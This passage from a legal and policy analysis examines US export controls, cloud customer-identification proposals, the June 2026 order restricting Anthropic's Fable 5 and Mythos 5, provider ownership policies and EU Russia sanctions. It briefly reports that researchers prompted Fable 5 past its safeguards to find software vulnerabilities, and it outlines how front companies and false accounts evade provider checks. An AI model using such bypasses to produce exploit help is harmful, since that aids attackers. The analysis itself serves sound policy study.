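| 200 H100s | 120 H100s (1.9 million TPP) | Yes, 60% | No |
| 20,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s (15.8 million TPP) | No, 5% | Yes |

An operator with a few hundred chips therefore cannot assume that it is too small to matter.

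If BIS's reading is right, some companies have been breaking the law since 2023 by supplying chips to data centres that mainly served Chinese customers. BIS advises companies in violation to submit a "voluntary self disclosure", and Katten recommends talking to a lawyer first. The National Law Review's lawyers call BIS's position retroactive, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes BIS's assertions about earlier data centres as "contestable". Exporters could cite BIS's own cloud opinions in their defence.

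BIS's reading has some merit, because "for" is broader than "to". When an operator buys chips to serve one customer, as Aolani reportedly planned to do for ByteDance, it looks much like buying them on the customer's behalf. The argument is much weaker for a data centre that opened with a mixture of customers and where Chinese companies later turned out to be using 51% of it, because the chip seller could hardly have known this when it shipped the chips. Even in the ByteDance case, BIS had published little at the time to suggest that the deal broke the rules.

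### What the rule does not cover

Section 744.24 does not cover data centres in the United States. A chip that stays in the country is not exported, and the National Law Review points out that a "transfer (in-country)" can take place only within a foreign country. Under this rule alone, a Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a licence, while an operator in Malaysia would need one for 758.

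Restricted companies can also rent less than the limit from several operators. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of five unconnected data centres would have 3,500 chips, but each operator would provide only 11.1 million TPP and would not know about the others. This would be a poor way to train one very large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but it would work much better for many smaller projects or for running finished models.

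The cloud opinions also continue to apply to most other computing. According to Legal 500, the new rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier position but does not overturn it. A company that rents out servers without the covered chips has no new duty under the rule.

### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of items under US jurisdiction. WilmerHale argues that the new rule appears to go further, because it also regulates a service that foreign companies provide. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let it restrict foreign adversaries' access to technology through cloud services, and WilmerHale infers from this that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm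 powers they believe they already have.

The bill has had some support from both parties but has not become law. Unless it passes before the outgoing Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The strength of the objection depends on where the chips are. When a company ships new chips to a data centre, an item crosses a border, and the 2018 Act expressly allows controls based on how foreign buyers will use an item. A licence condition about the data centre's customers fits this fairly well. The Finnish operator is a harder case because its chips are already installed and only the renters change. BIS has to call this change a transfer. Its regulations help its case because they already define a transfer to include a change of end use or end user within a foreign country. But BIS had also advised for years that a customer who rents computing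 power receives no item, and a court might find the two positions hard to reconcile.

Companies may also have trouble getting terms such as "significant volume" clarified, because the office that takes their questions did not write the rule. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

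### The Affiliates Rule

BIS has a separate rule on concealed ownership, but it is not currently in force. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and organisations to which exports need a licence. In September 2025 it published the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the 50% includes indirect holdings and the combined holdings of several listed parties. The rule also covers companies that belong to parties on a list of military end users or to certain people under US sanctions.

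BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, which in exchange suspended its restrictions on exports of rare earth minerals. Just before the year ended, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. The rule will take effect again after that date unless BIS acts again.

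Lawyers disagree more about what sellers must do during the suspension than about the dates. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that sellers must still look into a buyer's ownership under Red Flag 29, an item in BIS's guidance. This is doubtful, because the suspension covers the Affiliates Rule's changes to Part 732 of the regulations, where BIS publishes its red flags.

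If the Chinese group that owns 55% of the Singapore company were on the Entity List, the return of the Affiliates Rule would put the Singapore company under the same restrictions as the group. Until the rule returns, the Singapore company could buy American goods that the group could not, unless some other control applies. A data centre outside the United States that rents AI chips to the Singapore company already has to ask about the group under Note 3, whether or not the group is on any list.

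## What would the proposed US identification rule for cloud providers add?

The November 2026 rule applies only to large amounts of AI computing in foreign data centres. The Commerce Department's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 29 January 2024), would also cover data centres in the United States, small accounts and ordinary computing. It would make American cloud providers identify every foreign customer. The department has not issued a final version, so providers don't have to follow it.

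The proposal carries out two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 in response to cyberattacks launched from rented American servers. The White House also blamed foreign resellers for making it easier to "evade detection". In October 2023 Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, which told the Commerce Department to make foreign resellers check their customers and to collect reports on foreigners who train large AI models. Most of the proposal is therefore meant to help trace attackers, and it would not by itself stop a Chinese company from renting AI chips.

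### Where the proposal stands

Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, but the 2021 order is still in force. It relies mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president these powers only during a declared emergency. In March 2026 the president extended the national emergency over cyberattacks, and the White House (2026) listed the 2021 order among those issued under it.

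| Part of the proposal | Order behind it | Legal basis now |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying foreign customers and their beneficial owners | 2021 | Intact |
| Cutting off persons or countries | 2021 | Intact |
| Making foreign resellers run the same checks | 2023 | Arguable |
| Reporting foreign training of large AI models | 2023 | Very weak |

The reseller checks might survive because the 2021 order also requires the department to set out how providers verify any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee", and a reseller's customer looks much like a sub-lessee. The training reports are harder to keep because the instruction to collect them came only from the 2023 order, even though BIS did not cite that order in the draft regulation's formal list of legal authorities.

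The evidence on the proposal's current status is indirect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes it as proposed and not yet enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg did not list the proposal among the pending, long-term, completed or withdrawn rules in its 2026 summary of the department's regulatory agenda, and its 2025 summary did not mention it either. The closest entry in 2025 concerned cloud services supplied by companies under a foreign adversary's control, not the customers of cloud services. These omissions suggest that the department has set the proposal aside, but they do not prove it, because both summaries cover only trade rules.

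The department is not obliged to finalise the rule, since the 2021 order required it only to "propose" regulations, which it has done. But it could, in principle, finalise the parts that rest on the 2021 order without starting again, because the public has already been able to comment on them.

### Finding out which customers are foreign

The proposal defines cloud infrastructure broadly, including free trials, virtual private servers (rented portions of a machine), whole machines, and proxy services that relay other people's internet traffic. To qualify, a service must let customers run software they choose, so a company that only sells a model's answers through an API would probably fall outside the definition.

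Each provider would write a customer identification programme, modelled on banks' programmes. The provider would first have to establish whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are "US persons", and use "reasonable due diligence" to check any claim to be one. If they all are, the other duties don't apply. In practice, a provider would have to question its American customers too, because it couldn't otherwise identify the foreign ones.

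The definition of a US person leaves a gap because it includes any company formed under US law and anyone located in the United States. A Chinese group could form a Delaware company and appoint an American as its director. If no individual owned 25% of the group, the provider might find only US persons and stop checking. According to DT Next, some resellers of Claude access already form shell companies in the United States.

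Besides the contact and payment details described earlier, a foreign company would have to state where it was formed, who its beneficial owners are and where it will use the service. The provider would also log the date, time and IP address of each connection to the account. Unlike a bank, it would not have to collect a national identification number. BIS left this out because public comments had persuaded it that checking the numbers would be too burdensome.

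### Verifying customers and keeping track of them

Providers could verify identities through documents, other means such as databases, or both. They would have to form a "reasonable belief" that they know who the customer and any beneficial owners are, which is the same standard that applies to banks. Each provider's programme would have to explain when it will refuse, restrict or close an account, and how an honest customer who fails the check can correct the problem.

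The proposed rule is inconsistent about timing. One paragraph requires procedures for verifying customers before opening an account, while the next lets a provider set terms for using an account during verification. BIS asked the public whether it should allow customers to use accounts before verification is complete.

After opening an account, customers would have to tell the provider about new beneficial owners, and the provider would have to recheck its information periodically. The provider would also have to keep its records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

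Every year, the provider would certify to the department that its programme met the rule. It would list its foreign resellers and report how many foreign customers it had failed to verify, with a date for closing each of those accounts. It would keep the names of verified customers in its own files and hand them over only when investigators asked.

A provider could apply for an exemption from the identification programme, although it would still have to report AI training. To qualify, it would need a programme for detecting and stopping abuse, with a list of warning signs such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. The department would also consider whether the provider helped law enforcement and shared information with other companies.

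Exempting providers makes more sense when the concern is hackers, whose activity often exposes them, than when it is hidden controllers. A front company that trains a translation model for a concealed client does nothing that looks like a cyberattack, so an exempt provider might never ask who owns it.

### Answering for resellers

American resellers would count as providers, though they could adopt the programme of the company that supplies them. The department cannot regulate foreign resellers directly, so BIS would make their American suppliers responsible for them. A supplier would have to require each foreign reseller to run an identification programme. It would also have to collect information about that programme every year and give the department a copy within ten days if asked.

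If a supplier received evidence that a reseller was not running its programme, the supplier would have to start closing the reseller's account. If it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have 30 days to end the relationship. The supplier would not have to check the reseller's customers itself, so a dishonest reseller could still submit a well-written programme and not follow it.

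### Reports on AI training

A provider would have to report within 15 days any transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that it knew could lead to the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would name the customer and its ultimate beneficial owner. It would also give the planned dates, the estimated computation, the type of chip and the steps taken to protect the finished model from theft.

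The words "for, or on behalf of" extend this part of the proposal beyond the customer to the customer's client more directly than any other part. In one of BIS's examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign one, and the training must be reported even though an American company is doing it. However, BIS left the size of model that would count to later rules, so commenters could not tell how many customers the proposal would affect.

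The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade body, asked BIS to let providers rely on customers' certifications about their models (i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024)). The request is reasonable for ordinary customers, but if providers could rely entirely on certifications, front companies would sign false ones and the reports would mostly cover honest customers.

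### Cutting off persons and countries

The Secretary of Commerce could order providers to refuse accounts, or attach conditions to them, when a significant number of people in a country use American cloud services for cyberattacks or resell them to attackers. The secretary could do the same when a particular foreign person has a pattern of such conduct. The secretary would first have to consult other departments and consider the harm to American providers and legitimate business. An order would last up to 365 days unless the secretary extended it.

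BIS's text is also inconsistent on timing. Its commentary says an order would take effect 30 days after publication, but the draft regulation gives providers 180 days. Either delay would give an attacker plenty of time to move to another account.

An order could cover accounts held "for or on behalf of" a foreign person, including those held by fronts, but a provider could act only on the fronts it recognised. The maximum civil penalty for breaking the rule would be $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

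### What the public said, and what the checks would cost

BIS received 21 comments when it first asked for ideas in September 2021. Most commenters who discussed cost expected it to be substantial, and some thought the rule would fail because serious attackers know how to get past identity checks. BIS acknowledged the cost and allowed providers to fit their programmes to their size and risks. Its only real answer to the objection about evasion was that better records would help investigators.

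Several commenters said that applying the rule to American providers' foreign subsidiaries would go beyond the 2021 order, and BIS agreed to leave them out. This narrows the rule considerably, because a provider could serve foreign customers through a subsidiary in Ireland, for example. Others warned that foreign customers would move to non-American providers if the United States began cutting off accounts. BIS responded by requiring the secretary to consider competitive harm before doing so. Some commenters thought exemptions would avoid needless cost, while others thought they were contrary to the order's purpose.

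Some commenters also wanted to be sure that the rule would fit EU and Californian data protection law. BIS replied that it had tried to write the rule so that those laws either don't protect the information or exempt its collection. The draft would also limit access to the records to employees who need them. An agency normally answers comments on a proposal when it issues the final rule, so BIS has not yet had to answer those from 2024.

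BIS estimated that the proposal would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because BIS didn't know how many companies sell cloud services. It assumed 25 providers for the low estimate and 1,837 for the high one. The higher count includes every telecommunications reseller in the United States, although BIS accepted that most of them probably don't resell cloud services.

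The cost estimate for each company may be too low. BIS assumed that a company would check 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year, with each check taking 20 minutes and costing $39. A provider that opened a million foreign accounts a year would spend $39 million at that rate, although automated checks would presumably cost less. The calculation also leaves out existing customers, whom BIS's commentary includes in the programme. BIS said it lacked the data to put a value on the rule's benefits.

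### The Singapore customer

Suppose the Singapore company from the earlier example applies to use AI chips in Virginia through an American provider. The founder owns 45%. A Chinese group controls the other shareholders, X (30%) and Y (25%), and can appoint the sole director. The provider would have to identify the company because it was formed in Singapore. As explained earlier, the provider would record the founder and the director as beneficial owners, but not X or Y, because they are companies.

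Whether the group appears in the provider's records depends on the word "controls", because the definition covers an individual who "owns or controls" at least 25% of the customer. Perhaps nobody in the group owns that much, but the person who runs it decides how X votes its 30%, and so arguably controls those shares. If the provider read the definition this way and the customer answered honestly, the provider would record the group's head.

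The account's records might reveal more than the ownership form. If the group paid the bills directly, the source of payment would reveal its involvement, and so would the IP addresses if its engineers connected from Shanghai. The group could avoid both by paying through the Singapore company and having its engineers connect through the Singapore office.

Even if the provider discovered the group, the proposal would not require it to turn the company away. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) notes that the new duties would add to existing export controls and sanctions. The provider would have to refuse the company if one of those laws prohibited the sale or if the Secretary of Commerce had cut off the group's access. Otherwise, it could rent the chips to the company and keep the identification records on file.

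If the same company rented chips from a Malaysian operator instead, the proposal would apply only if the operator was reselling an American provider's service. So it would probably not have covered ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani, even though both companies' names were public.

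## What must a company selling access to an AI model find out?

No general US law requires a company that sells access to an AI model to identify its API customers or find out who owns them. The 2024 proposal would probably not apply to a company that sells only a model's answers, and the November 2026 rule concerns chips in foreign data centres. In practice, each provider decides which customers to serve and which ones threaten national security, an approach the Atlantic Council calls "company-first".

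Sanctions impose a narrower duty. American companies may not deal with people and organisations that the US Treasury has blocked, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia also restrict some cloud-based services, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The ban extends to companies majority-owned by blocked parties, so a provider that only checks customers' names against the Treasury's list may miss a prohibited customer. Model providers have good reason to ask who owns their customers, though no rule specifies how. It is also unsettled how far sanctions can restrict a model's answers, because the statute behind most sanctions protects "informational materials" and, according to the Harvard essay, Fable's answers arguably qualify.

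BIS can also privately notify a single company that a particular export needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In June 2026 it used one to restrict access to an AI model for the first time.

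### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to general customers, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

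At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any export of the models to any country or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply (*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026).

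Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Allies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, also lost access.

The order would have been hard to follow even with more time. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people register for such services with an email address and a form that doesn't ask their nationality, and that they can easily disguise their location. API access makes the problem worse. Suppose an American software company builds Fable 5 into a coding tool with 500 users. Anthropic sees one American account, but the licence requirement depends on the nationality of 500 people whom only the software company can ask. For this reason, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that they might need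 controls on their own internal tools and automated workflows.

Even a perfect nationality check would have missed many fronts. R Street points out that the order did not stop an American from querying the model and forwarding the answers abroad. Like the 2024 proposal, the order also had a gap for companies formed in the United States. A Chinese group's Delaware company with American staff could have met the order's terms, even though a Canadian programmer in Toronto could not.

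The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's version from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had demonstrated a dangerous bypass, and the administration imposed the control only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow technique that revealed minor, already known flaws. It later reported that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter. Anthropic's account is easier to check, because the other models are publicly available and the government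 has not published its evidence.

### How the order ended

On 26 June, Lutnick eased the order for Mythos 5 only. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which removed the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The annex listed American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. This was much easier to apply than the first order, because Anthropic only had to recognise the listed organisations and could leave them to know their own staff.

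Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Spencer Fane lists three commitments that Anthropic made in return: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. The detailed terms of these commitments remain undisclosed. Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

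None of the three commitments includes checking customers' identities or owners. Anthropic's main technical concession was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government initially restricted who could use the model, but eventually accepted limits on what the model would do for any user.

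### Was it an export?

Lutnick cited two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One of them, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia and certain other countries. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for this concern. But the order applied to every foreigner, while the section is about particular countries.

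The other power comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process the Act requires. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). He explained that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the process BIS uses for licences. His explanation doesn't answer the lawmakers' question about the Act's notice process.

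Both powers depend on whether using a model remotely is an export. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A Fable customer gets answers to questions but never receives the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and its older opinions on cloud computing support the same view.

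The department could reply that distillation lets a customer extract a model's abilities through its answers, so that access amounts to release. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original program from object code, with difficulty, but the rules still exclude object code from exports of this type. The comparison weakens the department's argument but doesn't refute it, since distillation through false accounts has reportedly happened on a very large scale. Even if millions of organised requests could release a technology, a single foreign customer's request would not necessarily do so.

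Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which might include an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack. The customer plainly receives the answer, which removes the difficulty about release. This theory would justify controls on dangerous answers. But to bar foreigners from all answers, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were unreliable, which was the fact in dispute.

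A lawsuit raised the matter, but the court did not rule on it. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Legion's developers included Canadians working from Canada, and that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion argued that the order exceeded the export control statute and that no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud. It asked the judge to set the order aside. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order.

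The department can therefore still claim the power. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the administration's voluntary process for releasing models. The November 2026 rule doesn't settle the question either, because BIS tied it to chip shipments. A provider that received a similar letter would have to obey it or risk prosecution while a court considered the law.

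### Whom the companies agree to serve

The law leaves the choice of customers mostly to providers, so their own policies matter more. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from places where Anthropic doesn't offer its products, such as China. The bar applies wherever the organisation operates, and it includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. Anthropic's reason was that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer.

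An Anthropic executive put the revenue lost from the company's ban on China-controlled firms in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns*. A lawyer quoted in the report called the ban the first formal, public one of its kind by a major American AI company.

Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how it adds up indirect stakes, so it is unclear whether the Singapore company in the earlier example would cross the 50% threshold. The more general wording about control might still cover the company if Anthropic knew that the Chinese group could appoint the company's director.

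OpenAI and Google are more permissive. In July 2026 both confirmed to the Financial Times that they had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of the Chinese groups Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. OpenAI told the newspaper that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access", according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*.

| Company | Hong Kong | Chinese-owned company in Singapore | What the company relies on |
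|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not served | Barred if its ownership puts it under Chinese control | The ownership rule, and systems that detect evasion |
| OpenAI | Not served | Some served | Serving only places where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse |
| Google | Served | Served | A usage policy that bans distillation |

Anthropic's policy is the only one of the three that depends on ownership, so it gives a Chinese group the strongest reason to hide. A Singapore subsidiary that wants OpenAI's models can apply in its own name, and OpenAI can then monitor its use. Such monitoring led OpenAI to suspend Alibaba-affiliated users over suspected distillation. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units*, it also reported them to the US government. Letting subsidiaries apply openly did not prevent the suspected copying, but it made the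 responsible customer easier to identify than in Anthropic's cases, where the alleged copiers used thousands of false accounts. However, OpenAI could detect the suspected copying only after it had sold to the group.

Anthropic enforces its policy partly by checking technical signs, such as a mismatch between an account's country and the time zone of the user's computer. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports, citing the Financial Times, that Chinese companies nevertheless used Claude through overseas subsidiaries and cloud platforms. These companies broke Anthropic's terms of service but reportedly no US or Chinese law.

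### Why the Singapore sales were lawful

Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are on the 1260H list, which names companies the Pentagon accuses of links with the Chinese military. The list mainly restricts what the Pentagon itself buys. It does not forbid American companies to sell to listed businesses or their subsidiaries, although *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) makes such sales sound like a breach by calling the list a blacklist. Alibaba is challenging its listing in an American court.

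The other possible obstacle, US export controls, applied at the time to particular entities and places, and Singapore was not a restricted destination for AI models. So OpenAI and Google would have broken no export rule even if they had known every shareholder of the three subsidiaries. A duty to identify owners would have made no difference here unless Congress or BIS had also prohibited the sales.

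The Affiliates Rule, which BIS has suspended until January 2027, would not have prohibited them based on the 1260H list, because the rule extends restrictions from other government lists. The Atlantic Council suggests expanding the rule as a starting point for checks on AI resellers and enterprise customers. For model access, BIS would also have to establish that an answer sent to Singapore is an export, a question that goes back to the June letter.

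### Checks on ordinary accounts

Most people who open an account never show an identity document. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* describes requests for a government ID as occasional. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks for "a few use cases", which customers may face when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine security reviews.

When Anthropic asks for proof of identity, an individual has to present a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept scans or digital IDs. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

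OpenAI asks more of organisations. According to its *API Organization Verification*, it may request official documents, proof that the applicant is authorised to act, and a description of what the organisation does or plans to do with its models. It may then compare the answers with business or tax records and screen for risk. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. Organisations that OpenAI turns down keep the access they already had, so the check controls access to particular models and features, not who may be a customer.

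On these help pages, neither company lists a customer's beneficial owners or ultimate parent among the details it requests. This is surprising for Anthropic, because its ownership rule depends on that information. Anthropic may ask larger customers during contract negotiations, and a registration number lets it look up shareholders in countries with open registers. Without these further steps, a small company that signs up online could be majority-owned from Shanghai and pass the check with accurate answers.

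Limiting each person to one account makes false accounts more expensive, but still cheap. If Anthropic had enforced this limit by verifying each of the 25,000 accounts in the alleged Alibaba campaign, the organisers would have needed 25,000 willing people. Resellers paid Indonesians about a dollar to open an account. At that rate, the organisers would have paid about $25,000, plus the cost of recruitment. A large laboratory could easily afford this, but recruiting so many strangers would be slow and hard to keep secret.

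### Vetting for the most capable models

Providers have been much more selective with models that could help in serious cyberattacks. Mythos 5 went to chosen Glasswing partners from the start, and after the June order the government approved the first organisations to regain access. That month, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that OpenAI did not want this to become "the long-term default".

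No general statute backs these arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process in which developers can show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Spencer Fane notes that the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing, but argues that the June letter made the voluntary process coercive in practice.

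Vetting works against fronts because a Glasswing partner has to be an organisation that Anthropic, and sometimes the government, has decided to trust, whereas an ordinary customer gets access unless something looks wrong. A company formed last month to hide its owner would have little chance, so a hidden controller would need influence over an established business or one of its employees. Approving an organisation doesn't show which of its staff and contractors will use the model.

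The method works better for a model with a few hundred suitable users than for one that is useful to almost everyone. Anthropic could sell Fable 5 to strangers because it relied on safeguards that treat every customer as a possible attacker. These safeguards give little protection against distillation, because a competitor can train its own model on harmless answers.

### Bills before Congress

Congress is considering several AI bills, but the main ones on model access would not create a general duty to identify customers. The bill most directly about distillation is the AI Cyber Defense Act, which Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced on 22 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, would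 work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. NIST would have to begin talking to companies within 180 days of enactment and publish the standards within a year of finishing them, but it would have no deadline for writing them.

Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports a sponsor's argument that distillation rewards stealing over innovation, because staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies. The bill's ownership test would exclude foreign businesses from helping NIST write the standards if they or their parent companies have headquarters in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba. The test would not stop a provider from selling to those businesses.

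The BLADE Act, which Senator Bill Hagerty and colleagues from both parties introduced in the summer, would have more effect on customer checks. According to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026), the government would publish a list of foreign entities that distil American models, and the Commerce and Treasury departments would impose export controls and financial sanctions on them. If the Treasury applied its usual 50% rule, providers would have to look for customers majority-owned by a listed laboratory. This could end open sales to a listed group's Singapore subsidiary. It would do less about a laboratory that already uses false accounts, since it does not apply in its own name.

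Other bills deal with the model or its developer more than with the customer. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes three of them:

- The Frontier Act would require audits of AI developers and let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".
- The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers of advanced systems keep a way to shut them down, which could include cutting off users.
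- The Stop Rogue AI Act, which its sponsors announced in September, would have NIST write guidelines on tracking AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, and on verifying who built them.

The kill-switch bill would not by itself have avoided the worldwide shutdown in June. Anthropic could already turn its models off, and did so within hours, but it had no way to tell which users the order covered.

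Like the Remote Access Security Act, these bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a bipartisan push to add stricter export controls on chip sales to the year-end defence bill, after new allegations about Nvidia's customer Megaspeed. The push does not cover access to models.

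## What do laws outside the United States require?

The American dispute over whether a model's answer is an export matters less in Europe, because EU sanctions can forbid a service directly. The EU has used them to ban supplying AI and computing services to Russian companies and the Russian government. Elsewhere, few laws deal with the party behind a cloud or AI account, and most of those concern false statements, sanctioned owners or the movement of hardware.

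### The EU's ban on AI and computing services for Russia

The EU's 19th package of sanctions over the war in Ukraine restricts AI services, high-performance computing and quantum computing for the Russian government and Russian entities, according to Crowell & Moring's *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2025). The restrictions took effect on 25 November 2025 as part of Article 5n of Regulation 833/2014, the EU's main law on trade with Russia.

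According to the European Commission's *Provision of Services* (2026), the ban stops a provider from letting a Russian company use a hosted model through an API, whether to write text, make images, translate or generate code. It also covers platforms on which the company trains a model, adapts one with its own data or runs one it already has. Renting out graphics chips is forbidden too. The Commission's examples start with a single virtual machine that has such a chip, so a provider can't rely on a minimum like the American limit of 758 H100s.

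EU law generally still allows providers to sell ordinary cloud services, such as storage, to Russian companies, but it bans some business and design software even when a provider supplies it through the cloud. A provider needs prior authorisation to sell the Russian government any service that isn't already banned, even storage.

National authorities can authorise banned AI and computing services for certain purposes, including humanitarian work and Russian nationals' contributions to international open-source projects. They can also authorise services for the exclusive use of a Russian company that an EU or partner-country company owns or controls. Each authorisation is valid only in the country that grants it.

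Roschier's *EU adopts 20th Russia sanctions package* reports that the EU's list of banned services has included managed security services since 25 May 2026. The 21st package followed in July and mainly tightened restrictions on energy, finance and cryptoassets, according to Albrecht vom Kolke, Benson and colleagues (2026) in *EU Adopts 21st Russia Sanctions Package*.

### A test of who benefits

Article 5n applies based on where a customer is established, not on its shareholders' nationality. Providers may not serve a Russian company's foreign branch, because the branch is legally part of that company. A foreign subsidiary is a separate company, so a provider may serve it unless the Russian parent would be the real beneficiary of the service.

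In the Commission's example, legal advice on a car lease for a subsidiary's local staff is unlikely to benefit the parent, but advice on a new global corporate structure is likely to. By the same reasoning, a Moscow bank's subsidiary in Kazakhstan could use a model to answer Kazakh customers' emails, but it could not use one to train a fraud-detection model for the bank to use in Moscow. A Kazakh company with no Russian shareholders could not do that training for the bank either, because the provider would be serving the bank indirectly.

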